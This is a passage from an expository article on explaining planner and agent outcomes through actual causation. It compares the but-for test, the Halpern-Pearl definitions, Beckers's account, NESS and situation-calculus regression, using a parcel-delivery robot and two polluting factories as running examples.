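# Explaining what an automated planner or agent brought about by testing for actual causes

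## What is being explained, and the ideas needed to explain it

In automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program called a planner works out in advance a sequence of actions, called a plan, that will reach a goal. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) notes that planners typically find their plans by heuristic search. This means they use rules of thumb to decide which possible continuations to try first. An agent, such as a robot, a vehicle or a piece of software, then carries out the plan in a world where other things happen too.

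The philosopher David Lewis took explaining an event to mean giving someone information about its causal history, and Miller (2018) starts from this view in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. But much of what comes before an event has nothing to do with it. The problem of actual causation is to find which of the events that took place on one occasion brought about a given outcome. People have worked on this problem since Aristotle, though formal mathematical accounts are recent, as Khan, Mehmood and Zilles (2026) remark in *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains*.

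### Three questions in one "why"

Someone who watches a robot unlock a door and leave a parcel inside might ask "why did you do that?" They might be asking about the outcome (what caused the parcel to be inside), a step (what the unlocking was for), or a choice (why the robot followed this plan when it could have gone round to the back).

Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, treat "why did you do that?" as a prime example of a simply worded question with a complicated intention. They suggest that in a long plan the questioner may have lost track of which later action the step supports, in which case it is enough to answer that action A is there so that action B can happen. In one of their examples, a planner for an electricity network reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon to prepare for the evening peak, when the network would be too heavily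 loaded to reconfigure. In a short plan the questioner can see such links unaided, and more likely means "I would have done something else". The answer then has to compare plans and show that the alternative fails or is no better.

Researchers call the alternative a foil. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) treats even "why this plan?" as having a foil, namely all the other plans. Of the 168 user questions about plans in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), 89.9% were contrastive and local, meaning they had the form "why A rather than B?" and concerned a particular part of a plan. Those users were looking at plans, though, so the figure is weak evidence about what people ask once something has gone wrong.

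Knowing a step's purpose or how the plan compares with others is not enough to establish what caused the outcome. For example, the robot may have turned its key in a lock that a caretaker had opened a minute earlier. The unlocking step still has a purpose in the plan, and the planner may have had good reasons for choosing that plan, but the step did not help deliver the parcel. Conversely, a doorstop can help cause a delivery even if no planner took it into account.

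The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Miller cites, separates two senses of "why". We answer "how come?" by describing a process and "what for?" by giving a reason. For example, planets are spherical because of physics, but ball bearings are spherical because their designers wanted them to be. Questions about an outcome are "how come?" questions, and questions about a step's place in a plan are "what for?" questions. Both can be asked about an agent's choice, because the agent had reasons for it and something caused the agent to have those reasons. Khan (2022), in *Behaviour Explanation via Causal Analysis of Mental States*, looks for these causes in the events that gave an agent its goals and knowledge.

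### States, actions and histories

Testing for actual causes requires a precise description of what the agent could do and what it did. A state records which facts hold at one moment. A fluent is a fact that actions can make true or false, such as whether a door is unlocked. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before an agent can perform it, and effects, the facts that it makes true or false. A goal is a set of facts that should hold at the end.

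Lindner and Olz combine these in *Step-by-Step Task Plan Explanations Beyond Causal Links*. An action is applicable in a state if the state contains all its preconditions. Applying the action overwrites the facts its effects mention and leaves the rest unchanged. A sequence of actions solves a planning problem if each action is applicable when its turn comes and the final state contains every fact in the goal.

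An action theory formally describes when each action is possible and what it changes. Much of the work on causes in sequences of actions uses action theories written in the situation calculus, a logical language for reasoning about change. Each action has a rule for when it is possible, and each fluent has a rule for when it holds. A fluent is true after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it was already true and the action did not make it false. Because the fluent rules cover what stays the same as well as what changes, they also determine what would have been true if an action had been missing.

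A history is the ordered list of actions and events that took place. It can differ from the plan because agents make mistakes and because natural events also occur. Batusov and Soutchanski's *Situation Calculus Semantics for Actual Causality* does not formally distinguish agents' actions from natural events, so everything in the history is a candidate cause.

An actual cause is a cause of a particular event. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) gives "smoking causes lung cancer" as an example of a general causal claim. His example of a claim of actual causation is that a car's faulty brakes caused an accident, and not the pouring rain or the driver's drunkenness. Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, add that general causal models are used for prediction, whereas actual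 causation concerns a single past event, possibly a rare one. An action theory is in effect a set of general laws, which may include that turning the key unlocks the door and that a remote signal unlocks it. If one person turned the key and another sent the signal, these laws alone do not settle which of them unlocked the door on this occasion.

An explanation of an outcome should meet at least two standards. First, it should be factual, meaning that every event it cites occurred. "The caretaker let the robot in" fails this standard if the caretaker was at home that day, even if she often lets the robot in. Halpern includes this requirement in the first clause of his definition of a cause. Second, an explanation should be non-spurious, meaning that the events it cites contributed to the outcome and did not merely precede it. Suppose the robot waves at a security camera on every run, and a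 delivery always follows. The wave would count as a cause of the delivery under a definition of cause as regular succession, which David Hume gave in 1748. An explanation can also combine a real cause with an irrelevant event. If dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, there would also have been no fire without the combination "dropping the cigarette and sneezing". Halpern needs a separate clause, which requires causes to be minimal, to exclude the sneeze.

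### The but-for test on a parcel robot

Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel behind a locked door. At the start, the robot has no key, the door is locked and the parcel is undelivered. The history is as follows.

| Step | Event | What must hold first | What it makes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot takes the key | Nothing | The robot has the key |
| 2 | The robot waves at the camera | Nothing | Nothing that bears on the door or the parcel |
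| 3 | The robot unlocks the door | The robot has the key | The door is unlocked |
| 4 | A second system unlocks the door remotely | Nothing | The door is unlocked |
| 5 | The robot delivers the parcel | The door is unlocked | The parcel is delivered |

Nothing in the story relocks the door, so the remote signal at step 4 reaches an unlocked door and doesn't change it. Most people asked what brought about the delivery would presumably name the key, the robot's unlocking and the act of delivery, and leave out the wave and the signal.

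The obvious way to get that answer from a computation is the but-for test: an event is a cause of an outcome if both occurred and the outcome would not have occurred without the event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) observes that Hume stated this alongside the regularity definition, apparently without noticing that it is a different idea. It is the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American criminal and tort law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the test is appealing because it isolates whether the act made a difference to how things went, which people care about. There is some evidence that people reason this way without prompting. In an experiment by Gerstenberg and colleagues, which Miller describes, participants watched two balls collide and judged what would have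 happened without the collision. Eye tracking showed that their gaze followed the path the ball would have taken.

Testing an event in a history requires deciding what "without the event" means when later actions depended on it. *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (Liu and Belle, 2025) gives a workable rule: remove the actions being tested, replay the rest in order, and skip any action that has become impossible. The paper applies the rule to opening stretches of a history, but it works equally well for single events. The skipping is essential because halting the replay at the first impossible action would give absurd results. Removing the act of taking the key would halt the replay at step 3, and the parcel would never arrive. Removing the unlocking would halt nothing, since the signal would open the door. Taking the key would therefore count as a cause and the unlocking would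 not, even though the key was useful only for unlocking the door. The rule assumes that the robot continues with its original list of actions and does not look for another way in.

With Liu and Belle's rule, the five removals come out like this.

| Event removed | What happens in the replay | Parcel delivered? |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the key | The robot cannot unlock the door; the signal unlocks it | Yes |
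| Waving at the camera | Everything else goes as before | Yes |
| The robot's unlocking | The signal unlocks the door | Yes |
| The remote unlocking | The robot has unlocked the door already | Yes |
| Delivering the parcel | The door stands unlocked and the parcel stays outside | No |

Only the delivery passes the test. "The parcel was delivered because the robot delivered it" is true, but it is the kind of obvious statement that Fox and colleagues warn against. The test correctly excludes the wave and the signal, but it cannot distinguish them from the key and the unlocking, which it also excludes.

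The test goes wrong because the history includes the remote signal, even though the signal did nothing to the door. If we delete the signal and run the test again, removing the key makes the unlocking impossible, and so the delivery too. Removing the unlocking makes the delivery impossible directly, and removing the wave still changes nothing. The test now correctly picks out the key, the unlocking and the delivery.

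### Preemption and overdetermination

The robot's unlocking preempts the remote signal. In preemption, one event brings about an outcome before a second event, which would also have sufficed, can do so. In the standard philosophical example, two children, Suzy and Billy, both throw rocks accurately at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle, and Billy's flies through the space where it had been. The bottle would have shattered even if Suzy had not thrown, yet hardly anyone doubts that her throw shattered it. In an example from Miller's survey that is even closer to the parcel robot, a man presses the remote control for his car after his wife has already unlocked it with the key.

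Philosophers distinguish early from late preemption. In an early case, something cuts the backup process short before the main one has finished, as when one assassin sees another pull the trigger and lowers his own gun. Lewis could handle this by defining causation through a chain of dependences. The victim's death depends on the bullet in mid-flight, because by then the second assassin has given up, and the bullet in mid-flight depends on the first assassin's taking aim. In a late case, the backup runs its course but arrives too late, and the chain is missing a link. The shattering does not depend on Suzy's rock in mid-flight, because Billy's is also on its way. The parcel history is a late case. The door's being unlocked just after step 3 depends on the robot, but the delivery does not depend on the door's being unlocked then, because the signal would have opened it in time.

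Without Suzy's throw, the bottle would have shattered a moment later. Lewis did not accept that calling this a different shattering solves the problem. If an event cannot survive any change in its timing or manner, far too many things become its causes. For example, someone who takes poison on a full stomach dies more slowly, so the dinner becomes a cause of the death. The parcel robot example has the same problem. Waving takes a few seconds, so a delivery defined by its exact moment depends on the wave, and the wave counts as a cause even though everybody wanted to exclude it.

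The Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) defines an effect as overdetermined if it has more than one sufficient cause. This broad sense covers both preemption and cases where the causes act together. Lewis used the word only for symmetrical cases, in which neither process forestalls the other. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) makes the definition relative to a theory of causation, so that there is overdetermination whenever the theory counts as a cause something that fails the but-for test. The broad sense is convenient here because the but-for test breaks down in the same way for preemption and for causes that act together. In both, changing any one of the candidate causes leaves the outcome as it was (*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, 2026).

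The case is symmetrical if the key and the remote signal release the lock at the same instant. Elimelech and colleagues give the example of two arsonists who each drop a lit match in a forest where one match would be enough to start the fire. Neither arsonist is a but-for cause of the fire, but by their account each is an actual cause. Lewis thought such cases were poor tests of a theory because people have no clear judgement about them. Anglo-American courts nevertheless hold both parties liable when each of two culpable acts was sufficient for the harm, even though neither act passes the but-for test that the courts profess to use. When one act preempted the other, they hold only the preempting party liable.

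That difference in treatment is a useful check on any attempt to fix the test. One could, for example, remove events in pairs. If neither the robot's unlocking nor the remote signal had occurred, the parcel would have stayed outside, so the pair passes. But this puts the signal on the same footing as the robot's key, just as it would if the two had released the lock together. The signal differs from the key because the door was already unlocked when the signal arrived, and the but-for test does not use that fact.

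## Two general tests: holding facts fixed, and necessary parts of sufficient sets

The but-for test fails because, if we remove the robot's unlocking from the parcel history, the remote signal opens the locked door, which it never actually did. To repair the test, Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed holding certain facts as they actually were, including the fact that the signal opened nothing, and then asking the but-for question again. The legal scholar Richard Wright instead proposed finding sets of conditions that were sufficient to produce the outcome and identifying which members were necessary for each set to be sufficient.

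### Causal models and interventions

Halpern and Pearl's test needs a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations that describe how they depend on each other. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) reviews the standard form, in which exogenous variables get their values from outside the model and endogenous variables get theirs from the equations. A model M is a pair (S, F). The signature S lists all the variables and the values each can take. F contains one function for each endogenous variable, which computes its value from those of the other variables. A context u assigns a value to every exogenous variable. If the dependencies contain no loops, the context determines the values of all the endogenous variables. We can compute the variables that depend only on u first, then the variables that depend on those, and so on.

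The equations run in one direction. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, use the example of a barometer, where lower air pressure lowers the reading but raising the reading does not raise the pressure. To see what follows from setting a variable X to a chosen value x, an intervention replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves the other equations unchanged. The notation [X ← x]φ means that φ would hold after this change. Only variables downstream of X can respond.

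The model used to define causes already contains causal information, but its equations, like the laws in an action theory, give only general effects. They do not specify what caused a particular outcome, so the definition is not circular.

### The modified Halpern–Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl published two versions of their definition, and Halpern later simplified it into a third, the "modified" definition. Let X be one or more endogenous variables, x their actual values and φ the outcome. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ in the model M and context u if three conditions hold.

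- **AC1:** (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ. The candidate cause and the outcome both occurred.
- **AC2:** There is a set W of other endogenous variables, with actual values w, and an alternative setting x′ of X, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. The outcome would have failed if X had been different and W had stayed as it was.
- **AC3:** X is minimal. No smaller part of X satisfies the first two conditions.

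If W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test, so any single event that passes the but-for test is an actual cause. If AC2 holds only when several variables change at once, they are a cause together, and Halpern calls each of them part of a cause.

In the story of Suzy and Billy, the model has variables for whether each child throws, whether each rock hits the intact bottle, and whether the bottle shatters. Billy's rock did not hit the intact bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. The same argument doesn't work for Billy's throw, because it would require holding fixed that Suzy's rock missed, when in fact it hit.

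The earlier versions also allowed W to take values it never had. For example, one could suppose that Billy didn't throw, and Halpern and Pearl then needed a further condition to keep Billy's throw from counting as a cause in the same way. Halpern defends the simpler rule by pointing out that people who argue for blaming Suzy cite what happened, namely that her rock hit and Billy's did not. He concedes that he knows of no convincing way to show that a definition of causation is the right one, and he thinks the most anyone can do is show that it is useful.

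Holding facts fixed still gives odd results in some cases. In one that Halpern discusses, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there, to make the bodyguard look good. If we hold the poison fixed, the victim would have died without the antidote, so the antidote counts as a cause of the survival. But the bodyguard only cancelled a danger that his own action had created. A robot that blocks a corridor and then clears it would presumably get the same undeserved credit. Halpern handles this case by adding assumptions about which situations are normal.

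### The parcel robot in two models

The parcel history needs six main variables, each equal to 1 if the thing was so and 0 if not: K (the robot takes the key), R (the robot unlocks the door), S (the second system sends its signal), D (the robot attempts the delivery), O (the door is unlocked when the robot attempts it) and P (the parcel ends up inside). The context sets K, S and D to 1. The simplest equations for the rest are:

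- R = K
- O = max(R, S)
- P = min(O, D)

The wave also has a variable, but it appears in no other equation, so changing it affects no other variable. AC3 therefore excludes it from every cause.

We call this the key-or-remote model. In it, the delivery attempt is a cause by the plain but-for test. The robot's unlocking is not a cause by itself. If we set R to 0, the signal still opens the door, and holding other facts fixed doesn't help, because all six variables actually had the value 1 and holding any of them at 1 does not stop the delivery. Setting both R and S to 0 does stop it, so the two unlockings are jointly a cause and each is only part of one. This is better than the but-for test, which could not distinguish the unlockings from the wave. But the signal and the key still have the same status in this model.

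The second model records which unlocking opened the door. It adds RO (the robot's key releases the lock) and SO (the signal releases the lock), and the signal can release the lock only if the key has not done so already:

- RO = R
- SO = min(S, 1 − RO)
- O = max(RO, SO)

The other equations stay the same. In the actual history RO is 1 and SO is 0, and the first model had no such 0 to hold fixed. If we hold SO at 0 and set R to 0, nothing releases the lock and the parcel stays outside. The robot's unlocking is therefore a cause by itself, and so is taking the key. The signal is not a cause, because the key would still have released the lock without it, and we cannot hold RO at 0 when its actual value was 1. Nor is the signal part of a larger cause, because if changing S along with other variables keeps the parcel outside, changing only those other variables while holding SO at 0 does too.

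| Event or fact | Key-or-remote model | Model recording which unlocking worked |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the key | Part of a cause, with the signal | Cause |
| Waving at the camera | No | No |
| The robot's unlocking | Part of a cause, with the signal | Cause |
| The remote signal | Part of a cause, with the key or the robot's unlocking | No |
| The delivery attempt | Cause | Cause |
| The door's being unlocked | Cause | Cause |

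### Who chooses the variables

The two models describe the same history with different variables. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, accepts this consequence. His definition establishes only that A is a cause of B in a model M. A may not be a cause of B in a closely related model, and there is not necessarily a right model. He considers this an advantage because it moves the dispute to which model better represents the aspects of the world that people want to reason about, which he notes is something lawyers argue about all the time.

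Halpern and Hitchcock argue that judgements of actual causation are partly subjective because they depend on the choice of variables, which is itself partly subjective. Once the variables are chosen, the world determines which equations are correct, and experiments can in principle test them. Asked what caused a traffic accident, an engineer may blame the road design, an educator the driver's training, a sociologist the pub by the highway and a psychologist the driver's recent break-up. A suitable choice of variables can accommodate each answer.

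They also draw a practical rule for preemption. Anyone arguing that one event and not its rival was the cause needs a model with a variable whose value depends on which of them produced the outcome. In court this might be the side on which a bullet entered the body, and for the robot it is the state of the lock when the signal arrived. If the log lists the commands each system sent but not whether the lock moved, an explanation program has no evidence for the second model, however good its definition of causation is.

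The freedom to choose goes further than this rule suggests. In Halpern's forest fire example, lightning and a dropped match both occurred, and either was enough to start the fire. If the model has variables only for lightning, match and fire, the lightning and the match are jointly a cause. Suppose we add a variable for "match but no lightning" and let the fire depend on the lightning or on this new variable. Because the new variable was actually 0, we can hold it there, and the lightning becomes the only cause, with the match not part of any cause. Halpern accepts this too, because whoever builds such a model has shown an interest only in whether the lightning was responsible. But apart from an intermediate step, the model has the same equations as the second parcel model. A modeller could therefore use them for a key and a signal that released the lock at the same instant, and the signal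 would not be part of any cause, although it had done as much as the key.

In one example, an engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, and the tracks rejoin further on. If a single variable records which track the train took, the flip is not a cause of its arrival. If the model has separate variables for "went left" and "went right", the flip is a cause, because we can set the switch to left while holding fixed that the train did not go left, and the train then does not arrive. Similarly, a robot's choice between two equally good corridors could become a cause of the delivery if the model had a separate variable for each corridor.

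Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that, when choosing variables, a modeller should not use two that stand for logically related events, such as saying hello and saying hello loudly, since an intervention could then require something impossible. Read strictly, this might exclude "match but no lightning". They also suggest adding variables one at a time and checking whether the verdict changes. If it settles, that is a strong reason to trust it, but if it keeps changing, a lawyer could fairly object. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (Halpern, 2014) discusses this instability and argues that many supposed counterexamples to the definition conflate two different stories, which extra variables separate. None of this gives a procedure for finding the right variables. Liu and Belle, who compared the modified definition with their own test for action histories, list the criteria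 for modelling a causal setting as an open question.

### What causal models lack for plans

A planner's description of the world contains several things that a causal model does not, including time order. In the second parcel model, the modeller had to encode in the equation for SO that the key came first. Halpern notes that one can index variables by time instead, and that this changes nothing essential in the rock example. Time indexing would not fix the key-or-remote model, though. If we gave that model one variable for the door after step 3 and another for the door after step 4, both would be 1, so there would still be no 0 to hold fixed, and the two unlockings would remain a joint cause.

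Causal models also lack objects. Their variables form a fixed list, so a rule such as "a key opens its own lock" has to be repeated for every key and every lock. The formalism doesn't distinguish actions, which happen at a moment and have preconditions, from states, which last until something ends them. The robot's unlocking the door and the door's being unlocked are both variables with the value 1, which is why both appear as causes in the table. Causal models also don't enforce preconditions, so an intervention can make the robot turn a key it does not have.

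Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, add that without this distinction one cannot separate making a fact false from preventing an event, and they consider prevention far more complex. In support, they cite Pearl himself, who wrote with Mark Hopkins that structural models are "less than ideal" for questions of actual causation, which need a language suited to changing situations.

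Halpern and Pass later loosen some of these limits by no longer tying the definition to causal models. In their version, A is a cause of B if both are true, if there is some true statement C such that B would be false were A false and C still true, and if A is minimal. C states the facts held fixed. This definition applies in any framework that has an account of counterfactuals ("if this were so, that would be so"), including frameworks with time, beliefs and nested counterfactuals. One could ask whether the robot's belief that the door was locked caused it to fetch the key, or whether "the key or the signal" was a cause, neither of which the original definition can express. The new definition also permits backtracking, where supposing a change leads one to revise what came earlier. For example, if the door had still been locked after step 3, the robot must have failed to take the key. However,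 the user has to supply a satisfactory account of counterfactuals.

In *Counterfactual spaces*, Park, Yang and Icard (2026) develop a more general mathematics of counterfactuals to address other restrictions, such as the ban on loops and the poor fit with processes in continuous time. The modified definition is still in use. In *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026) adopt it for the first procedure that provably finds every actual cause in a causal model without loops. They show that the procedure is practical for models of up to 15 variables.

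### Actual causes between two kinds of explanation

*Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) ties actual causes to explanations that people can act on. This gives a reason to want to know the actual causes, which the Halpern–Pearl definition does not provide.

Beckers defines a sufficient explanation as values for some variables, together with a network of variables that carry their influence to the outcome. As long as nobody interferes with the network, those values guarantee the outcome, whatever values the remaining variables take. Such an explanation is good if no other true one uses fewer values or a smaller network. A counterfactual explanation also gives alternative values that would have guaranteed a different outcome, with certain facts held fixed. Beckers proves that this matches the dependence in the modified Halpern–Pearl definition.

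Actual causes lie between the two. For Beckers, X = x rather than X = x′ is an actual cause if X = x belongs to a good sufficient explanation and x′ could not have replaced x there. The outcome may still occur under x′, as long as x′ doesn't guarantee it. Every counterfactual explanation contains an actual cause, but not every actual cause yields a counterfactual explanation.

His loan example shows how the middle position is useful. A bank grants a loan if income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000, and an applicant's savings consist of an initial deposit plus three tenths of income. One applicant earns 250,000 and deposited 50,000, which makes savings of 125,000. The income alone guarantees the loan, but the loan does not depend on the income, because the deposit would have been enough without it. Still, earning 250,000 rather than 200,000 is an actual cause, since 200,000 would not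 have guaranteed the loan without savings. An applicant who stays in the job can therefore spend the savings and still get the loan, but one who moves to a job paying 200,000 should be more careful with them.

The clause about replacement also rules out some false causes. Suppose a fire in an office sets off the sprinklers, which put it out. Given working sprinklers, the fire guarantees that the building does not burn down, but it would be absurd to call the fire a cause of the building's survival. Beckers's definition avoids this because the absence of a fire would have guaranteed the same thing without relying on the sprinklers.

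Beckers's definition makes each unlocking a full cause in the key-or-remote model. The robot's key and the signal can each guarantee the delivery, together with the delivery attempt, whatever the other does. That seems the better verdict if the two did act together, and it agrees with the courts' practice of holding both parties liable. In the model that records which unlocking worked, the signal is again not a cause, so the choice of variables matters as much for Beckers's definition as for Halpern's.

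### The NESS test

Wright's NESS test, which he devised for tort law (the law of liability for harm), also starts from sufficiency. A condition was a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions that actually held. The condition must be necessary for the set to be sufficient, but it need not be necessary for the outcome. The idea goes back to Hume's definition of cause as regular succession. John Stuart Mill added that an outcome can have several distinct sufficient sets. J. L. Mackie treated each element of a set as a cause, whereas Mill had used the word only for the whole set.

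If the key and the signal release the lock at the same instant, the test counts both as causes, because each forms a sufficient set with the delivery attempt and is necessary to that set. The actual parcel history is harder because the signal at step 4 and the delivery attempt at step 5 also look sufficient for the parcel to end up inside, which would make the signal a cause. Whether they are sufficient depends on what "sufficient" means, and Halpern complains that definitions in ordinary English leave the reader to work that out. Wright answers that a set is causally sufficient only if it fulfils every condition in the "if" part of the relevant causal law. If the law about remote unlocking begins "if the door is locked and a signal arrives", the signal's set is not sufficient, because it does not fulfil the condition that the door is locked.

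Sarmiento and colleagues turn this into a formal definition for action languages, which, like the situation calculus, describe how events change fluents. They distinguish actions, which an agent chooses to perform, from exogenous events, which happen automatically as soon as their triggering conditions hold. Several events can occur at once. They also distinguish an event's listed effects from its actual effects, which are the facts it made true that were not already true. The remote signal has one listed effect but no actual effect in the parcel history.

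Their definition has three layers:

- A **direct NESS-cause** connects an event to a fact. The fact was false just before the event, the event made it true, and it stayed true up to the time in question. For a condition of the form "A and B", one collects the events behind each part. For "A or B", one collects the events behind every alternative that holds at that time.
- A **NESS-cause** may lie further back. If a direct NESS-cause is an exogenous event, one looks for the causes of its triggering conditions, and repeats this until reaching deliberate actions or the start of the story.
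- An **actual cause** connects two events. One event is an actual cause of another if it is a NESS-cause of the other's triggering conditions.

Sarmiento and colleagues translated these definitions into answer set programming, a form of logic programming, and proved that the program returns exactly the causes the definitions specify.

### Two factories and a village's water

The running examples concern a village that gets its drinking water from a river fed by a lake. The village's treatment plant can clean the water only if pollution stays below a threshold. Two factories, each controlled by an automated agent, discharge wastewater into the lake. One makes connected speakers and the other makes life-saving medicines. A separate plant normally treats the medicine factory's waste, but it has been out of order since the beginning of the month.

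In the preemptive case, the speaker factory starts production and its waste brings the lake to the threshold. A few hours later the medicine factory starts too, and pollution rises to twice the threshold. The village loses its water. In the duplicative case, everything is the same except that the factories start together. Under the but-for test, neither factory counts as a cause in either case, since either one alone would have done the damage.

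The formal version has two exogenous events. The first is a discharge, which occurs if there is speaker waste, or if there is medicine waste and the plant that treats it is out of order. The discharge pushes the lake over the threshold. The second event is the failure of the village's plant, which occurs if the lake is over the threshold. This failure leaves the inhabitants without water.

For the duplicative case, the program works backwards from the harm. The direct NESS-cause of the loss of water is the failure of the village's plant. The discharge put the lake over the threshold, which triggered that failure. Both alternatives in the discharge's triggering condition held, so the program returns both factories' decisions to start production. It also returns the broken treatment plant, a condition that predates the story.

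In the preemptive case, the speaker factory's waste triggers the first discharge, and the chain continues to the harm as before. The medicine factory's waste arrives for a second discharge, and its start is an actual cause of that discharge. But the lake is already over the threshold, so the second discharge has no actual effect, and only the speaker factory is a cause of the harm.

### Is the definition free of policy choices?

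Sarmiento and colleagues describe their definition as factual and independent of policy choices. They follow Wright, who divided a finding of liability into three stages: whether the conduct was of a kind that can create liability, whether it contributed to the harm, and whether other causes reduce or cancel the liability. Wright held that only the second stage is purely factual.

They have a good case for the first half of the claim. Showing that the robot's unlocking was a cause under the Halpern–Pearl test requires imagining that a working signal reaches a locked door and fails to open it. They quote Halpern admitting in a talk that the corresponding step in the rock example is "sort of violating the way the world works". Their own definition doesn't require imagining anything like this. It does involve a small counterfactual, whether a smaller group of simultaneous events would have produced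 the same facts, but this can be checked using the ordinary rules of the domain.

It is harder to accept that the definition is independent of policy choices, as another of their examples shows. Three switches are wired in parallel, and a person strapped to electrodes receives a shock if the power is on and at least one switch is closed. With the first switch open, somebody closes the second. A moment later, somebody else closes the third while another person turns on the power. The definition counts all three acts as causes of the shock. Sarmiento and colleagues considered excluding the closing of the third switch because the second was already closed, but decided that which switch was closed first matters to responsibility, not to causation.

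In the pollution case, however, the medicine factory is not a cause, because its waste came second. The cases differ because both factories' waste acts on a single fluent, the lake's being over the threshold, while each switch has its own fluent. If closing a switch made true a shared fluent such as "there is a closed path through the switches", the third switch would have changed nothing and would not be a cause. The result for the parcel history also depends on the choice of fluents. With one fluent for the unlocked door, the signal is not a cause of the door's being open to the robot, but with separate fluents for "released by key" and "released by signal", either of which lets the robot in, both unlockings are causes.

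So applying the definition involves no further choices once the domain has been described, but someone has to choose the description. Halpern takes much the same position on causal models. This is slightly less of a problem for planners than in legal cases, because a planner's action theory is usually written before anything goes wrong, when nobody could pick the fluents to suit a verdict.

### Events that set the stage

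Another choice in the definition matters more for explaining plans. Sarmiento and colleagues want to find the decisions behind an outcome, so they end the chain at any deliberate action. The robot delivered the parcel by an action of its own, so the chain stops at step 5 and leaves out the key and the unlocking. If unlocking the door had instead made a chute drop the parcel inside automatically, the unlocking would be a NESS-cause of the delivery. The definition works best when deliberate acts set off automatic consequences. *Integrating Temporality and Causality into Acyclic Argumentation Frameworks using a Transition* (Munro, Sarmiento and colleagues, 2023) applies it to such a case, a dialogue in which a physician and a radiologist argue about how to scan a baby. Stating an argument is an action, and the resulting changes in which arguments are acceptable are exogenous events.

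LeBlanc (2018), in *Explaining Actual Causation via Reasoning About Actions and Change*, includes events before the last deliberate action that "set the stage" for the one that completed the outcome. If Suzy loads a gun and shoots a turkey, the shot kills it, but an explanation that leaves out the loading is incomplete. If the gun was loaded from the start, the loading may matter less. LeBlanc defines three roles for events. A transition event changes the world from a state where the outcome does not hold to one where it does. An outcome-supporting event occurs earlier and secures some other part of the outcome. A transition-supporting event secures a precondition of the transition event.

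In her worked example, the outcome consists of six facts, A to F. The first event makes E true, the second makes D true, and the third makes A and C true, with B following automatically from C. F held all along. The third event is the transition event, but it accounts for only half of the outcome. The first two are outcome-supporting events because they supplied E and D. The first is also transition-supporting, since the third event could not have occurred without E. This division suits planning goals, which often contain several facts that different steps achieve at different times. A test that returned only the last step would attribute all of those facts to it.

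In the parcel history, the delivery is the transition event, and it required an unlocked door. LeBlanc credits a fact to the most recent event that changed it from false to true. Here that event is the robot's unlocking of the door, because the door was already unlocked when the signal came. Taking the key is not a supporting event for the delivery, since the robot needed the key to unlock the door, not to carry the parcel through it. To identify the key's role, one has to repeat the analysis for the unlocking.

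## Tracing an outcome back through the action history

Batusov and Soutchanski's definition includes the repetition that LeBlanc's analysis needs. They start at the end of the history, find the action that brought about the outcome, work out what that action needed to succeed, and then look for the action that supplied it. The method doesn't require anyone to choose which facts to hold fixed. It relies on the situation calculus to turn a question about one moment into a question about an earlier one.

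### Situations, axioms and regression

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes proposed the situation calculus in 1969. Its situations are histories of actions, not states. S₀ is the initial situation, where nothing has happened yet, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from performing action a in situation s. If a robot takes the key and then waves, the resulting situation is do(wave, do(take, S₀)). Fluents take a situation as an argument, so Unlocked(s) means the door is unlocked in situation s.

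A precondition axiom gives the conditions under which an action is possible. The parcel robot needs two:

- Poss(unlock, s) ↔ HasKey(s)
- Poss(deliver, s) ↔ Unlocked(s)

Taking the key, waving and sending the signal are always possible. A successor-state axiom gives the conditions under which a fluent holds after any action a:

- HasKey(do(a, s)) ↔ a = take ∨ HasKey(s)
- Unlocked(do(a, s)) ↔ a = unlock ∨ a = signal ∨ Unlocked(s)
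- Delivered(do(a, s)) ↔ a = deliver ∨ Delivered(s)

If someone could relock the door, the last part of the axiom for Unlocked would become "Unlocked(s) ∧ a ≠ lock".

Axioms of this form are the logician Raymond Reiter's solution to the frame problem, which is that an action leaves almost everything unchanged and nobody can list all of it. Reiter assumed that the modeller has listed every way each fluent can change, so anything not listed stays the same. The search for causes depends on this assumption. If a caretaker can also unlock the door but the axiom for Unlocked omits her, the search will never identify her action as a cause.

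Regression rewrites a question about the state after an action as an equivalent question about the state before it. Regressing a formula through an action means replacing each fluent with the right-hand side of its successor-state axiom, substituting the action for the action variable *a*, and simplifying. For example, "is the door unlocked after the robot waves?" becomes "is waving the same as unlocking, or the same as sending the signal, or was the door unlocked already?", which reduces to "was the door unlocked already?". If the robot unlocks the door instead, the question reduces to "true". *Logical Foundations for Actual Causality* (Batusov and Soutchanski, 2019) traces the idea to the chemist Elias James Corey, who worked backwards from organic molecules in the 1960s to find ways of making them. Richard Waldinger brought it into artificial intelligence in 1975, and Reiter adapted it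 to the situation calculus in the 1990s.

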